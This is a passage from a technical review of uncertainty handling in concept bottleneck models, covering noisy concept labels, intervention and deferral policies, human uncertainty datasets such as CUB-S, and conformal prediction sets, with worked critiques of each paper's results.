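where π(c | x) is the probability that the model gives to c. For a single concept, let p be the probability of the labelled value. If the drawn value agrees with the label, the two terms cancel and training makes no adjustment. If it disagrees, the loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p.

A disagreement happens with probability 1 − p. Cross-entropy pushes the logit towards the label with a strength of 1 − p, so the average push under CPO is (1 − p)². This is never larger than the push under cross-entropy, and the paper proves that wrong labels therefore shift CPO's gradient less. The proof doesn't explain much, however, because multiplying cross-entropy by 0.1 would also reduce the shift.

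The size of the gradient from wrong labels relative to correct ones matters more. Suppose the model gives a plainly visible concept a probability of 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the concept's logit has magnitude 0.1 for a correct label and 0.9 for a wrong one. Under CPO the magnitudes are 0.01 and 0.81, so wrong labels have more relative influence than under cross-entropy. CPO's robustness more likely comes from its gradient shrinking quickly once a label has a fairly high probability, which gives the network little further training signal to finish memorising any label, right or wrong.

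The same formula implies that CPO's outputs are too close to 0.5. For the 100 identical photographs with 30 wrong labels, the pushes balance at p = 0.60, not 0.70. If 99 of the 100 labels agree, the pushes balance at 0.91. These values don't match the label frequencies, although the paper claims that CPO learns the concepts' probability distribution directly. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with cross-entropy gives "white underparts" a probability of 1.00 when a white-breasted bird is visible and 0.01 when a block covers it. The CPO model gives 0.71 and 0.53. Its probability for the covered bird is much more sensible, but 0.71 is low for a plainly visible breast.

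On CUB without added errors, CPO raised the class accuracy of a joint CBM from 75.3% to 80.0% and its concept AUC from 0.937 to 0.952. On CelebA, class accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.0%, but concept AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.857. CPO adds no parameters and very little training time.

The paper also flipped labels at rates based on the CUB workers' certainty ratings, from 10% of the labels rated most certain to 40% of those rated least certain. CPO reached 79.3% class accuracy and a concept AUC of 0.913, compared with 73.3% and 0.876 for cross-entropy. This test is more realistic than uniform flips, but it still treats the original class-level labels as correct.

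Further tests altered labels within groups, for example from red wings to brown ones. With 40% of the groups altered, the CPO model still classified 78.0% of the birds correctly, two percentage points fewer than without added errors, but its concept AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.695. As in the joint models of Park and colleagues, the errors affected class accuracy much less than the meaning of the concepts.

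### The comparison with ProbCBM

An appendix to the CPO paper compares CPO's uncertainty estimates with ProbCBM's. The researchers covered random parts of the CUB training images with blocks of three sizes and checked whether uncertainty rose for concepts that the model had predicted correctly. It rose more consistently for the CPO and cross-entropy models than for ProbCBM, whose uncertainty seemed to vary almost at random.

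But the models' uncertainties are different quantities. For the CPO and cross-entropy models, the appendix uses 4c(1 − c), where c is the predicted probability and the factor of 4 makes the maximum 1. For ProbCBM, it uses the volume of the Gaussian, also rescaled. If a block lowers a correct probability from 0.95 to 0.80, the CPO and cross-entropy measure rises from 0.19 to 0.64. ProbCBM's probability could fall just as much while the volume of its Gaussian stayed the same.

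The test also favours c(1 − c) because it includes only correct predictions. Their probabilities start on the right side of 0.5, so a moderate loss of evidence usually moves them closer to 0.5, which raises c(1 − c). Kim and colleagues' comparison, which had ranked ProbCBM first, also mixed two measures.

The results suggest that Gaussian volume is an unreliable sign of covered evidence. They don't show that ProbCBM's probabilities fail to respond; computing c(1 − c) for all three models would test that. The paper calls CPO's overall advantage over cross-entropy in this test "modest", so most of the gap to ProbCBM may come from the choice of measure.

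CPO spread the increase in uncertainty more evenly across the concepts. The paper presents this as an advantage of CPO, but a block that hides only the legs should mainly increase uncertainty about the leg concepts.

### Labels from other models

Many datasets have no concept labels, so researchers obtain them from language models or vision-language models. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to annotate each CUB species with the standard concepts. They report that its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. This figure probably isn't the share of all labels that match, because marking every concept absent would match far more often.

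A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels reached 68.5% class accuracy, compared with 74.3% for human labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels had reduced accuracy more. ChatGPT gave every photograph of a species the same labels, so a model could still use them to identify the species even where they misdescribed the bird. Class accuracy is therefore a poor way to check whether labels from another model are correct.

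Gao and colleagues use evi-CEM, their model with evidence counts, to find and correct unreliable labels. They start with soft labels from MONET, a vision-language model trained on skin images and medical texts. MONET computes each image's similarity to a phrase for the concept and to a neutral reference phrase, and a softmax turns the two similarities into a label. The softmax divides the similarities by 0.01, so the label is 0.73 when the concept phrase's similarity is only 0.01 higher, and 0.95 when it is 0.03 higher.

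Evi-CEM's concept layer first trains on these soft labels. The researchers then flag concepts with an uncertainty mass of at least 0.6, meaning α + β is at most 3.3. For each flagged concept, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and fit a concept activation vector to separate the two groups. An image's soft label becomes 0 if the image falls on the negative side and stays the same otherwise. The method can therefore remove a false "plaque" label but can't restore a missing one, since a label of 0.1 stays at 0.1 even if the image falls on the positive side.

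The researchers retrained the model on the corrected labels of 13,305 images and tested it against dermatologists' labels. Concept AUC rose from 72.9% to 78.6%, while two methods designed for noisy labels reached about 74%. Diagnosis AUC rose from 89.4% to 90.1%, which is within the variation between runs. The correction used 100 human-labelled images per flagged concept, so part of the gain may come from this extra supervision. Correcting randomly chosen concepts using the same number of labelled images would show how much selecting concepts by uncertainty contributes.

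Because evidence counts reward consistent labels, a concept that MONET gets wrong in the same way every time can escape correction.

### A guarantee about the label set

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) presents ULCBM, which attaches statistical guarantees to automatic labels. GPT-3 lists candidate concepts for each class. The object detector Grounding DINO looks for them in each training image and gives every match a confidence between 0 and 1. ULCBM keeps a concept if its confidence is at least 1 − λ. A conformal procedure uses held-out images to choose a single λ for all images.

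The guarantee covers three losses, which measure the quality of an image's set of concepts:

- Discriminability compares the similarity between the image and the selected concepts with its similarity to the concepts of other classes.
- Coverage measures how close in meaning each candidate for the class is to the nearest selected concept.
- Diversity measures how much the selected concepts differ in meaning.

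The user sets a limit for each loss, and ULCBM uses the smallest λ that satisfies all three limits. If new images are exchangeable with those set aside, the average losses stay below the limits. This guarantee holds however the label errors are distributed.

However, none of the three losses measures whether a concept is visible in the image. The losses never increase as the set grows, so adding "yellow crown" to the set for a bird whose crown is hidden, or even visibly black, can't break the guarantee. The limits ensure that the sets contain enough suitable concepts, but not that the labels are correct. The detector also searches only for concepts that GPT-3 listed for the image's true class, so the class label determines which concepts it can find.

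The resulting labels are 0 or 1, and the model trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy, so a match just above the threshold counts as much as a nearly certain one. If few images have a reliable label for a concept, ULCBM cuts out a patch that shows it and pastes the patch into another image of a class that has the concept. It avoids pasting over areas where concepts were reliably detected, and then sets the concept's label to 1 for that image.

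On CUB, ULCBM reached 75.5% class accuracy, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM, which also takes its labels from an object detector. Accuracy on the worst-classified species rose from 20% to 25% with the pasted patches, a difference of one or two photographs in a typical species' test set. On CIFAR-10, ULCBM's average discriminability loss was 0.68, below the chosen limit of 0.7. VLG-CBM's was 0.99, but it wasn't designed to meet that limit. Li and Huai don't report how often ULCBM's labels match human annotations, although CUB has annotations for every photograph.

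## Choosing which concept to check, and using unsure answers

A person can correct a model's concept predictions while it is in use, whatever the quality of the training labels. But checking all 112 concepts for every bird is impractical, so the order matters. Hoffmann and colleagues call the rule for selecting a concept a *policy* and the rule for setting its new value a *strategy*. Most policies depend on how uncertain the model is about each concept, but most experiments assume that the person answering is always certain.

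### Starting with the concept nearest 0.5

The simplest policy asks first about the concept whose probability ĉ is closest to 0.5. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* gives each concept the score

1/|ĉ − 0.5|

and starts with the highest. For the bird on the twig, "grey legs" at 0.55 scores 20 and "yellow crown" at 0.95 scores 2.2, so the birder first gets the question about the legs. Ranking concepts by entropy produces the same order. ProbCBM's policy of starting with the widest Gaussian can produce a different one, because the width doesn't depend only on the probability.

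On CUB, halving the class error took 12 concept corrections when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, and 43 in random order. The difference was smaller when each question covered a whole group of concepts, such as wing colour: 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11. The group comparison is closer to how a birder would answer.

Checking concepts in random order is an easy baseline to beat. A model that gets 97% of the CUB concepts right makes three or four mistakes per bird, and checking 20 of the 112 concepts at random would fix fewer than one of them on average. The other checks would mostly confirm that an absent concept is absent.

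In the study, correcting the concepts with the largest actual errors first worked exceptionally well on every dataset, but it isn't a usable policy because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. Ranking concepts by how close their predictions are to 0.5 can't reproduce this order because it leaves confident errors until last.

### Whether the answer would change the class

A concept can be very uncertain without affecting the prediction. If every plausible species has grey legs, the answer to the question about leg colour won't help to choose between them. Another policy in the same study therefore scores each concept by the expected change in the class probabilities:

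(1 − ĉ) KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where ŷ is the current class prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after someone sets the concept to 0 or 1. This was the best usable policy on SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, although its advantage over random order was smaller there than on CUB. For 112 concepts it requires 226 runs of the class predictor, which normally costs far less than an expert's time.

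Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, also take into account what each question costs. Their policy, CooP, scores a concept by

α × entropy + β × influence − γ × cost,

with weights tuned on held-out images. The cost matters for chest x-rays, where a non-expert can identify a support device but some other concepts need a radiologist. CooP first calibrates the concept probabilities, because a badly calibrated model would ask the wrong questions. With five questions per image, it achieved gains of 5–10% over competing methods on CUB, chest x-rays and knee x-rays.

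CooP's influence term averages the predicted class's probability over the possible answers before comparing it with the current probability, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose species A has a probability of 0.64 when the predicted probability of "grey legs" is 0.55. The probability of species A would become 0.9 if the birder entered grey and 0.2 if she entered another colour. Either answer would change it by at least 0.26, but the average over the answers is 0.585, so the influence is only about 0.06. The KL score avoids this problem because it measures each change before averaging.

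Choosing the right concepts to check helps only if correcting them improves the class prediction. Almudévar and colleagues found that the class error of ordinary CBMs can rise when people correct several concepts. The researchers attribute this to leakage.

### When the person cannot tell either

These policies send the most uncertain concept to a person on the assumption that she knows the answer. But if leaves hide a bird's legs, she can't see them either. Tests on CUB usually don't reveal this problem because the simulated expert returns the species' listed leg colour even when the legs are hidden.

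Suppose the model gives "grey legs" a probability of 0.5 and the person can only guess. Her answer then provides no information. The model also gives "yellow crown" a probability of 0.8, and the crown is in plain view, so she would be right 95% of the time and her answer would provide 0.49 bits on average. If she were always right about both, asking about the legs would be better, since her answer would provide 1 bit compared with 0.72 for the crown.

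The best questions are therefore about concepts that the model is uncertain about but the image shows clearly, such as the crown of an unfamiliar juvenile bird in a sharp photograph. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) moves toward this by adding the person's confidence to a selection rule that also uses the model's uncertainty and the concept's importance for the class.

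### Simulated doubt: UMNIST and CheXpert

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people can enter a probability instead of 0 or 1. They mostly selected concepts at random, to separate the effect of uncertain answers from that of the selection policy.

They first built UMNIST, a dataset with an adjustable amount of uncertainty. Each example consists of ten images of handwritten zeros and ones, and the task is to count the ones. Each concept is whether a particular image is a one. The concept label is a random number between 0 and δ for a zero, and between 1 − δ and 1 for a one. Each image is blended to match its label, so a zero with the label 0.3 becomes a blend of 70% zero and 30% one. The labels are all certain at δ = 0 and random at δ = 1.

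Ordinary CBMs and concept embedding models trained on labels without uncertainty gained much less from interventions as δ increased. This may be because small errors from uncertain answers add up. In a simplified case where the class predictor sums the concept values, ten zeros would total about 3 with δ = 0.6, rather than the 0 they would total if the answers were certain.

Training with some uncertainty helped, even when the test used a different amount. Models trained with δ at 0.2 or 0.4 performed better at test values of 0.4 and 0.6 than models trained on labels with no uncertainty. Training with too much uncertainty made the models worse, which is unsurprising, since labels become less informative as δ grows.

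When only half of the UMNIST concepts had labels, random interventions lowered the accuracy of ordinary CBMs, and uncertain answers lowered it further. Concept embedding models were more robust.

In CheXpert, a dataset of chest x-rays, the task was to predict whether an image shows no abnormality, using 13 other concepts. Simulated uncertainty again reduced the benefit of interventions, and training with uncertainty again recovered part of it.

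CheXpert also has "uncertain" marks, which make up about 5% of its annotations. When Collins and colleagues entered these as 0, the model couldn't distinguish "uncertain" from "absent", and interventions helped less than with a non-zero value. The value used during training made little difference, partly because the marks are rare. The marks come from written radiology reports, so they may reflect errors in extracting the labels as well as doubts about the image.

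### What "probably" means

The CUB workers marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use these marks in an intervention, someone has to convert them into numbers. Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably". If "probably" means 0.7, an attribute marked as probably present gets 0.7 and one marked as probably absent gets 0.3. The choice of value alone sometimes changed class accuracy dramatically.

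Each mark also covers a whole group of attributes, so it doesn't show which of them the worker doubted. The uncertainty can be *broad*, applying to every option in the group, or *narrow*, applying only to a few. If a worker says a belly is "probably" grey, the broad reading gives grey 0.7 and each of the other 14 colours 0.3. These values add up to 4.9, as if the belly were expected to have about five colours.

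Collins and colleagues illustrate the difference with an annotator who is certain that a beak isn't rounded but can't decide between "dagger-like" and "pointed". Her answer should be 0 for rounded, 0.7 for dagger-like and 0.3 for pointed. Under the broad reading, "rounded" would rise to 0.3, although she has ruled it out.

To see how this affects a prediction, suppose there are three species, one for each beak shape, and the class predictor scores each species by multiplying the value for its beak shape by 4. The softmax then gives these probabilities.

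| How the answer reaches the class predictor | Dagger-beaked species | Pointed-beaked species | Round-beaked species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow values entered directly | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Broad values entered directly | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Average of the predictions for a dagger-like and a pointed beak, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The broad reading almost triples the probability of the species the annotator ruled out. The last row, which sums over possible concept values instead of entering decimals directly, matches her stated probabilities more closely. Entering the narrow values directly gives the pointed-beaked species about half the probability it gets from the average.

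In the CUB experiments, treating the uncertainty as broad made interventions substantially less useful. Training on moderately soft labels again improved robustness, and labels that averaged all annotators' answers for a species improved it most. Class accuracy was also much higher when the researchers used such averages as the corrections at test time. However, every photograph of a species has the same averages, so entering them partly reveals the species. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that averaged answers describe the photographs better.

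### CUB-S: probabilities from people

Collins and colleagues asked people for probabilities directly, to avoid guessing what "probably" means. They recruited 89 participants online, and each annotated all 28 concept groups for two bird photographs. The resulting 4,984 soft annotations form the dataset CUB-S. For each group, participants selected the options they considered plausible and dragged a bar to set a probability for each. About half of the photographs were ones that several trained models had all misclassified, so the set was harder than average.

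Participants often gave some options much higher probabilities than others, which a single mark such as "probably" can't express. But attributes they gave low probabilities were present more often than they stated, and attributes they gave high probabilities were present less often. The researchers suggest that people saved effort by selecting only a few options and by rounding near-certainty up to 100%. The most common answers were 0% and 100%, with another peak at 50%, the bar's default position.

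Most participants had a low expected calibration error, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The many correct zeros for rare attributes, such as purple, also make the average look better. The researchers used the species' average CUB annotations as the correct answers, so they may have counted an accurate description of an atypical bird as an error.

Concept embedding models struggled with these answers, and training on soft CUB labels only partly solved this. Collins and colleagues also tested an idealised policy called Skyline, adapted from CooP's evaluation. It tries the person's answer for each remaining concept and selects the one that most increases the probability of the true class. No real policy can do this, because it requires knowing the class and all the answers beforehand.

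Accuracy rose quickly at first, but even with Skyline, some of the last answers lowered it, and some correct classifications became wrong. A policy for real people therefore has to cover when to stop asking or when to disregard an answer, as well as what to ask.

### Learning when to hand a concept over

In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a model to compare its own reliability with a particular expert's. For each concept, the model outputs "absent", "present" or "defer". If it defers, the expert's answer replaces the prediction. The model can also defer the final classification.

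The goal is to minimise the number of errors plus a cost λ for each question. An ideal model would therefore defer a concept when

P(expert is wrong | x) + λ < P(model is wrong | x).

Suppose the model has a 45% chance of being wrong about a bird's legs. If leaves hide the legs and the expert is just as likely to be wrong, the model should keep its own prediction. If the legs are visible and the expert is wrong only 5% of the time, the model should defer to the expert as long as λ is below 0.40. A rule based only on how far the model's predicted probability is from 0.5 would treat both cases the same.

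The number of errors isn't differentiable, so training uses a substitute. For a yes-or-no concept with label c and expert answer h, the loss is

−ln q(c) − (1 − λ)[h = c] ln q(defer) − λ[h ≠ c](ln q(0) + ln q(1)),

where q is the model's probability for each output and a square bracket equals 1 if the condition in it is true and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards deferring when the expert is right. The third rewards not deferring when the expert is wrong. The method therefore needs the expert's answers on the training images, including the wrong ones.

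Concept deferral helped when the expert's concept answers were always right. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, the 16 concepts couldn't distinguish some classes, such as cats and deer. With λ = 0, the full model reached 98.4% class accuracy and left about 18% of the classifications to people. Accuracy was 91.9% when the model could defer only the class and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. At λ = 0.5, the full model's accuracy fell to 82.9%.

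On CUB, the researchers used the workers' certainty ratings to simulate fallible answers about concepts, but assumed that the expert always knew the species. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%, and allowing the model to defer concepts didn't improve classification. Class accuracy was nearly perfect for λ up to 0.05, but only because the model left almost every classification to the expert. At λ = 0.1 it classified about 75% of the birds itself, and at λ = 0.5 about 89%.

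The paper also shows a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow for which the model deferred five of the 112 concepts to a simulated expert. The expert's answers changed the prediction from the wrong species to the right one. Pugnana and colleagues take this as a sign that the model involves people only when they are likely to help. But grass covers part of the bird's underparts, and its back is hardly visible. A person looking at the photograph would also find concepts about these parts difficult to judge, and the simulated expert may have known more than the photograph shows.

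### Choosing questions when a network answers

If a network answers the questions instead of a person, it makes sense to start with the most reliable concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that selects concepts one at a time. A network called the querier chooses the next concept based on the answers so far, a concept predictor answers yes or no, and a classifier updates the diagnosis.

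The original method learns which concepts are informative on average. In bowel cancer diagnosis, it might learn to check for abnormal lymph nodes, and it would do so even in images where no lymph nodes are visible. The concept predictor would still output a prediction, and the classifier would use it like any other.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues test two remedies. One hides an answer from the classifier if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The other gives the querier the uncertainty of every concept, so that it can learn to balance reliability against informativeness. This second remedy also adds a training penalty for each wrong answer the querier selects, and it stops asking questions once the classifier's confidence is above a threshold and has barely changed over the last few questions.

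The table compares both versions with the original method when it uses every concept. It shows accuracy and the average number of concepts used.

| Dataset | Original method, all concepts | Uncertain answers hidden | Uncertainty given to the querier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 81.2%, 38 concepts | 83.5%, 23.7 concepts | 90.4%, 23.5 concepts |
| BrEaST (breast ultrasound) | 86.5%, 7 concepts | 88.1%, 6.6 concepts | 89.3%, 7.0 concepts |
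| OAI (knee x-rays) | 52.6%, 10 concepts | 51.3%, 8.2 concepts | 60.2%, 7.2 concepts |

Giving the uncertainties to the querier worked best, although it saved almost no questions on the ultrasound images. Compared with the original method, it also lowered the calibration error of the diagnosis from 0.062 to 0.037 on the skin lesions and from 0.105 to 0.076 on the knee x-rays.

The paper attributes more of the improvement to the penalty than to the stopping rule. On the skin lesions, however, accuracy was 82.2% with neither, 81.3% with the penalty alone, 84.7% with the stopping rule alone and 90.4% with both. Most of the gain there came from using them together, possibly because the penalty moves unreliable answers towards the end, where the stopping rule can leave them out.

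The best results came from using Monte Carlo dropout on the concept predictor. A concept's uncertainty is the average of p(1 − p) over repeated runs plus the variance of p, where p is the predicted probability. The researchers suggest that this works better than entropy because it captures both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But the sum always equals p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. For example, two runs that give 0.05 and 0.95 have the same total, 0.25, as two runs that both give 0.5. The measure therefore ranks concepts by how close their average probability is to 0.5, and its advantage over entropy probably comes from averaging several runs.

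### Telling a language model how reliable each attribute is

A language model can also predict the class from a list of attributes, which can include how certain each one is. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* compared the model's decisions when given the same attributes with and without this certainty information. The main experiments used three open models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 32 billion parameters and no extra training, so larger or newer models may behave differently.

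For CUB, the models received the attributes a worker had marked as present, along with seven to nine candidate species. Adding "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" to each attribute raised the macro-F1 score, which weights all classes equally, by 2.0 to 7.8 percentage points. Two other models that also received the photograph improved less, with changes between −0.1 and +2.1 points.

The largest effects appeared on SUN, a dataset of scenes such as parks and coffee shops. A vision-language model scored 20 attributes for each image, and each language model received the ten highest-scoring ones. To check whether the language models were using the scores, the study put the attributes in random order and sometimes attached the scores to the wrong attributes.

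| Model | Macro-F1 without scores | With correct scores | With shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Correct scores helped much more than shuffled ones, so the models related each score to its attribute. For two of the three models, even shuffled scores were better than none, which suggests that part of the gain comes from something other than information about which attributes are reliable.

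The scores also made weak evidence less harmful. When the list grew from three attributes to ten, 18 predictions across the three models changed from right to wrong without scores, and 7 did with them.

The language model didn't necessarily become more certain when its decision improved. On skin lesions, when confidence values from the concept classifiers changed Llama's diagnosis from wrong to right, the average entropy of its prediction rose slightly, from 0.674 to 0.686.

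The evidence on human certainty is weaker. On CUB, the workers' certainty barely indicated which final classifications were correct, with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.47 for the two models tested, where 0.5 is chance. On SUN, the vision-language model's scores reached an AUC of about 0.8. The CUB experiment also had no version with shuffled certainty marks, so some of its gain may not depend on which attributes the workers doubted.

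## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

A score of 0.8 for "yellow crown" is useful to a birder only if she knows how often such scores are right. Conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of possible answers. The user chooses an error rate. If it is 10%, the set contains the correct answer for at least 90% of images on average, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Conformal prediction is more often applied to the predictions of a finished model, but ULCBM applies it to automatic training labels.

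### From calibration images to a threshold

The most common version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained model, some labelled *calibration* images not used in training, and a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly an answer fits an image. For a yes-or-no concept, a simple score is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer. The model gives the bird on the twig a probability of 0.55 for "grey legs", so "present" scores 0.45 and "absent" scores 0.55.

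The procedure computes the score of the correct label for each of the n calibration images and sorts these scores. For an error rate α, the threshold is the score at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new image contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

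*Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that this works. The proof assumes that the calibration images and the new image are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. If there are no ties, the score of the new image's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99 scores. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold.

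The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. However, a poor model gives many correct labels high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Having too few calibration images also makes the sets larger. With nine images and an error rate of 5%, the threshold would have to be the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is set to infinity and every set contains every answer. A finite threshold at this error rate requires at least 19 images.

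### Present, absent, both or neither

For a yes-or-no concept, there are four possible sets. Which one a middling probability produces depends on the threshold.

| Probability of "grey legs" | Set with a threshold of 0.6 | Set with a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | {present} | {present} |
| 0.55 | {present, absent} | empty |
| 0.05 | {absent} | {absent} |

A set with both answers is always correct, but the reader learns from it only that the model couldn't rule out either answer at the chosen error rate. This could be because leaves hide the bird's legs or because the species is unfamiliar.

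With this score, an empty set also means only that the probability is close to 0.5, not that the legs are neither grey nor not grey. Empty sets appear when the model is more accurate than the user asked for. If it gets 97% of the labels right, at least 90% of the correct labels score below 0.5, so the threshold is also below 0.5. The procedure can then leave some sets empty and still meet its target. A reader should treat "both" and "neither" as no answer, and can get rid of empty sets by choosing a lower error rate.

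A set with one answer is more informative than a set with both, but it isn't necessarily right 90% of the time. Suppose 50 of 100 sets contain both answers and the rest contain one. The sets with both can't be wrong, so all ten permitted errors can fall on the other 50, and a single answer is then right only 80% of the time. If instead eight of the 100 sets are empty and the rest contain one answer each, the empty sets count as eight of the ten errors, so 90 of the 92 single answers can be right.

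The guarantee also applies to one concept at a time. With 112 concepts and an error rate of 10% for each, about 11 sets per bird can be wrong. Dividing the 10% by 112 would cover all the labels at once for 90% of birds, but each concept would then need at least 1,119 calibration images.

Qian and colleagues instead score a complete list of concept values by adding up the differences between the predicted probabilities and the list's zeros and ones. A single threshold then applies to the whole list, but the resulting set can be hard to read. If the predicted probabilities for all 112 concepts are very close to zero or one and the threshold is 2.5, the set contains all 6,329 lists that differ from the prediction in at most two places.

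### Comparing a bird with a typical list for each class

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) uses sets of classes instead. Its model, CLPC, learns one *prototype* per class, a list of zeros and ones showing which concepts a typical member has. For each class, CLPC adds up the differences between the predicted concept probabilities and the prototype, then chooses the class with the smallest total.

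In the paper's example with eight concepts, the total distance to the nearest prototype is 1.4. A concept the class should lack but the model scores at 0.5 contributes 0.5 to this total, and a required concept scored at 0.7 contributes 0.3. A reader can therefore see which concepts fit the class badly.

Training starts from a finished concept predictor. It moves each prototype towards the concept scores of its own class and away from those of other classes, with penalties that favour short lists and values near 0 or 1. The values are then rounded.

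In the conformal step, the nonconformity score of a class is the distance from the concept scores to that class's prototype. The prediction set contains every class whose distance is within the threshold, so it is empty if no prototype is close enough. The guarantee covers only the class, not the concepts. The set can include a bird's true class even if the model gets its leg colour wrong, because one wrong concept adds at most 1 to the distance.

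Zhang and colleagues tested the model with an error rate of 5% on CUB, Derm7pt (skin lesions) and RIVAL10 (photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset | Average set size | Empty sets | Reported set accuracy | Correct class in the set, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1 | 53.3% | 94.97% | about 44% |
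| Derm7pt | 3.38 | 0% | 94.43% | about 94% |
| RIVAL10 | 1 | 5.37% | 99.92% | about 95% |

An empty set can't contain the right class, so the reported accuracy of 94.97% on CUB must leave out the empty sets. Over all the photographs, coverage is about 44%, not the guaranteed 95%. A logistic regression on the same concept scores reaches about 65% by the same calculation. On Derm7pt, CLPC comes close to its target, but its sets contain on average more than three of the five diagnoses.

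Such a large gap on CUB suggests that the calibration and test images weren't exchangeable. Zhang and colleagues describe the calibration images as held out, but they also report much lower accuracy on CUB's test images than on its training images. If the concept predictor had been trained on the calibration images, their distances would have been unusually small and the threshold too strict.

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used ten images per species from the CUB test set for calibration and met or came close to its coverage targets. Its model uses learned visual features without names, and its prediction sets group species that share the features most active in the image. For a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is hard to see, the set contains several black birds. The average set grew from 1.22 species at an error rate of 12% to 9.05 at 5%. With the usual score based on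 class probabilities, it grew only from 1.16 to 2.41, so keeping similar species together made the sets much larger at low error rates.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted up to 50% of the concept scores for each test image, moving each chosen score to a random value on the other side of 0.5. CLPC classified more images correctly than logistic regression on all three datasets, especially at moderate and high corruption. Zhang and colleagues suggest that logistic regression loses more accuracy because it gives some concepts very large weights.

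This test measured only whether the nearest class was right, not whether the sets contained the right class. The coverage guarantee no longer applies, because the calibration images were clean. Corrupting a score that was close to the right value typically adds about 0.75 to the distance from the correct prototype, so heavy corruption should make most sets empty. Empty sets would be a sensible response to unreliable concepts, but they would also reduce coverage.

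### Concept sets and class sets that agree

*Neuro-symbolic* models combine a neural network with logical rules, and in some of them fixed rules determine the class from the concepts. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses chest x-rays with four possible findings: fracture, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), airspace opacity, and a nodule or mass. The severity grade is the number of findings present, from 0 to 4.

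Suppose the concept sets leave fracture and opacity open and rule out the other two findings. Four lists remain: no findings, only a fracture, only an opacity, or both. The class set, which has its own threshold, contains grades 1, 2 and 3. It contradicts the concept sets because it excludes grade 0, which the list with no findings implies, and includes grade 3, which requires three findings, more than any remaining list has.

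Their method, COCOCO, removes every list whose grade is not in the class set and every grade that none of the original lists produces. This leaves three lists and grades 1 and 2. The result also adds the information that the patient has a fracture, an opacity or both, which separate sets for the two findings can't express.

A second round of removal is never needed, because after the first, each remaining list supports a remaining grade and each remaining grade is supported by at least one remaining list. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that no larger pair of consistent sets exists within the original two, so the method removes only lists and grades that contradict the other set.

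Revision can still remove a correct answer. If the class set misses the correct grade, revision also removes the correct list of findings from the concept set. With error rates of α for the class and β for the complete concept list, each revised set keeps its correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α − β, if the rules are right. If both sets start with 90% coverage, the guarantee for each is therefore only 80% after revision.

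The target coverage before revision was 90% in the experiments. The table compares COCOCO with an earlier method that revises the class set but not the concept set.

| Images | Concept lists per image, class set revised | Concept coverage | Concept lists per image, both sets revised | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 5.30 | 91% | 2.90 | 83% |
| RIVAL10 | 6.33 | 92% | 5.85 | 84% |
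| Pairs of handwritten digits | 100 | 100% | 12.13 | 90% |

For the chest x-rays, 55% of the unrevised concept lists agreed with the class set, compared with 100% after revision. Both methods had the same class sets, which averaged 1.60 grades and had 88% coverage. The revised concept lists are shorter partly because their coverage is lower, since a concept set calibrated to 83% from the start would also be smaller than one calibrated to 91%.

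In the digit experiment, the class is the sum of two digits, and the model was trained without digit labels. Its concept set contained all 100 possible digit pairs, so it was useless. The 12 pairs left after revision are those whose sum is in the class set. They show which digits could produce the predicted sum, but not how well the model recognises either digit.

The guarantee weakens when the rules are incomplete. In the RIVAL10 experiment, dogs and horses have the same concept list, as do cars and trucks, so the rules identify the class only 80% of the time. The guaranteed class coverage falls to 62%, although the observed coverage was 89%. The chest x-ray rule is exact only because Bortolotti and colleagues defined the severity grade as the number of findings, whereas real diagnoses seldom follow exactly from a few findings.

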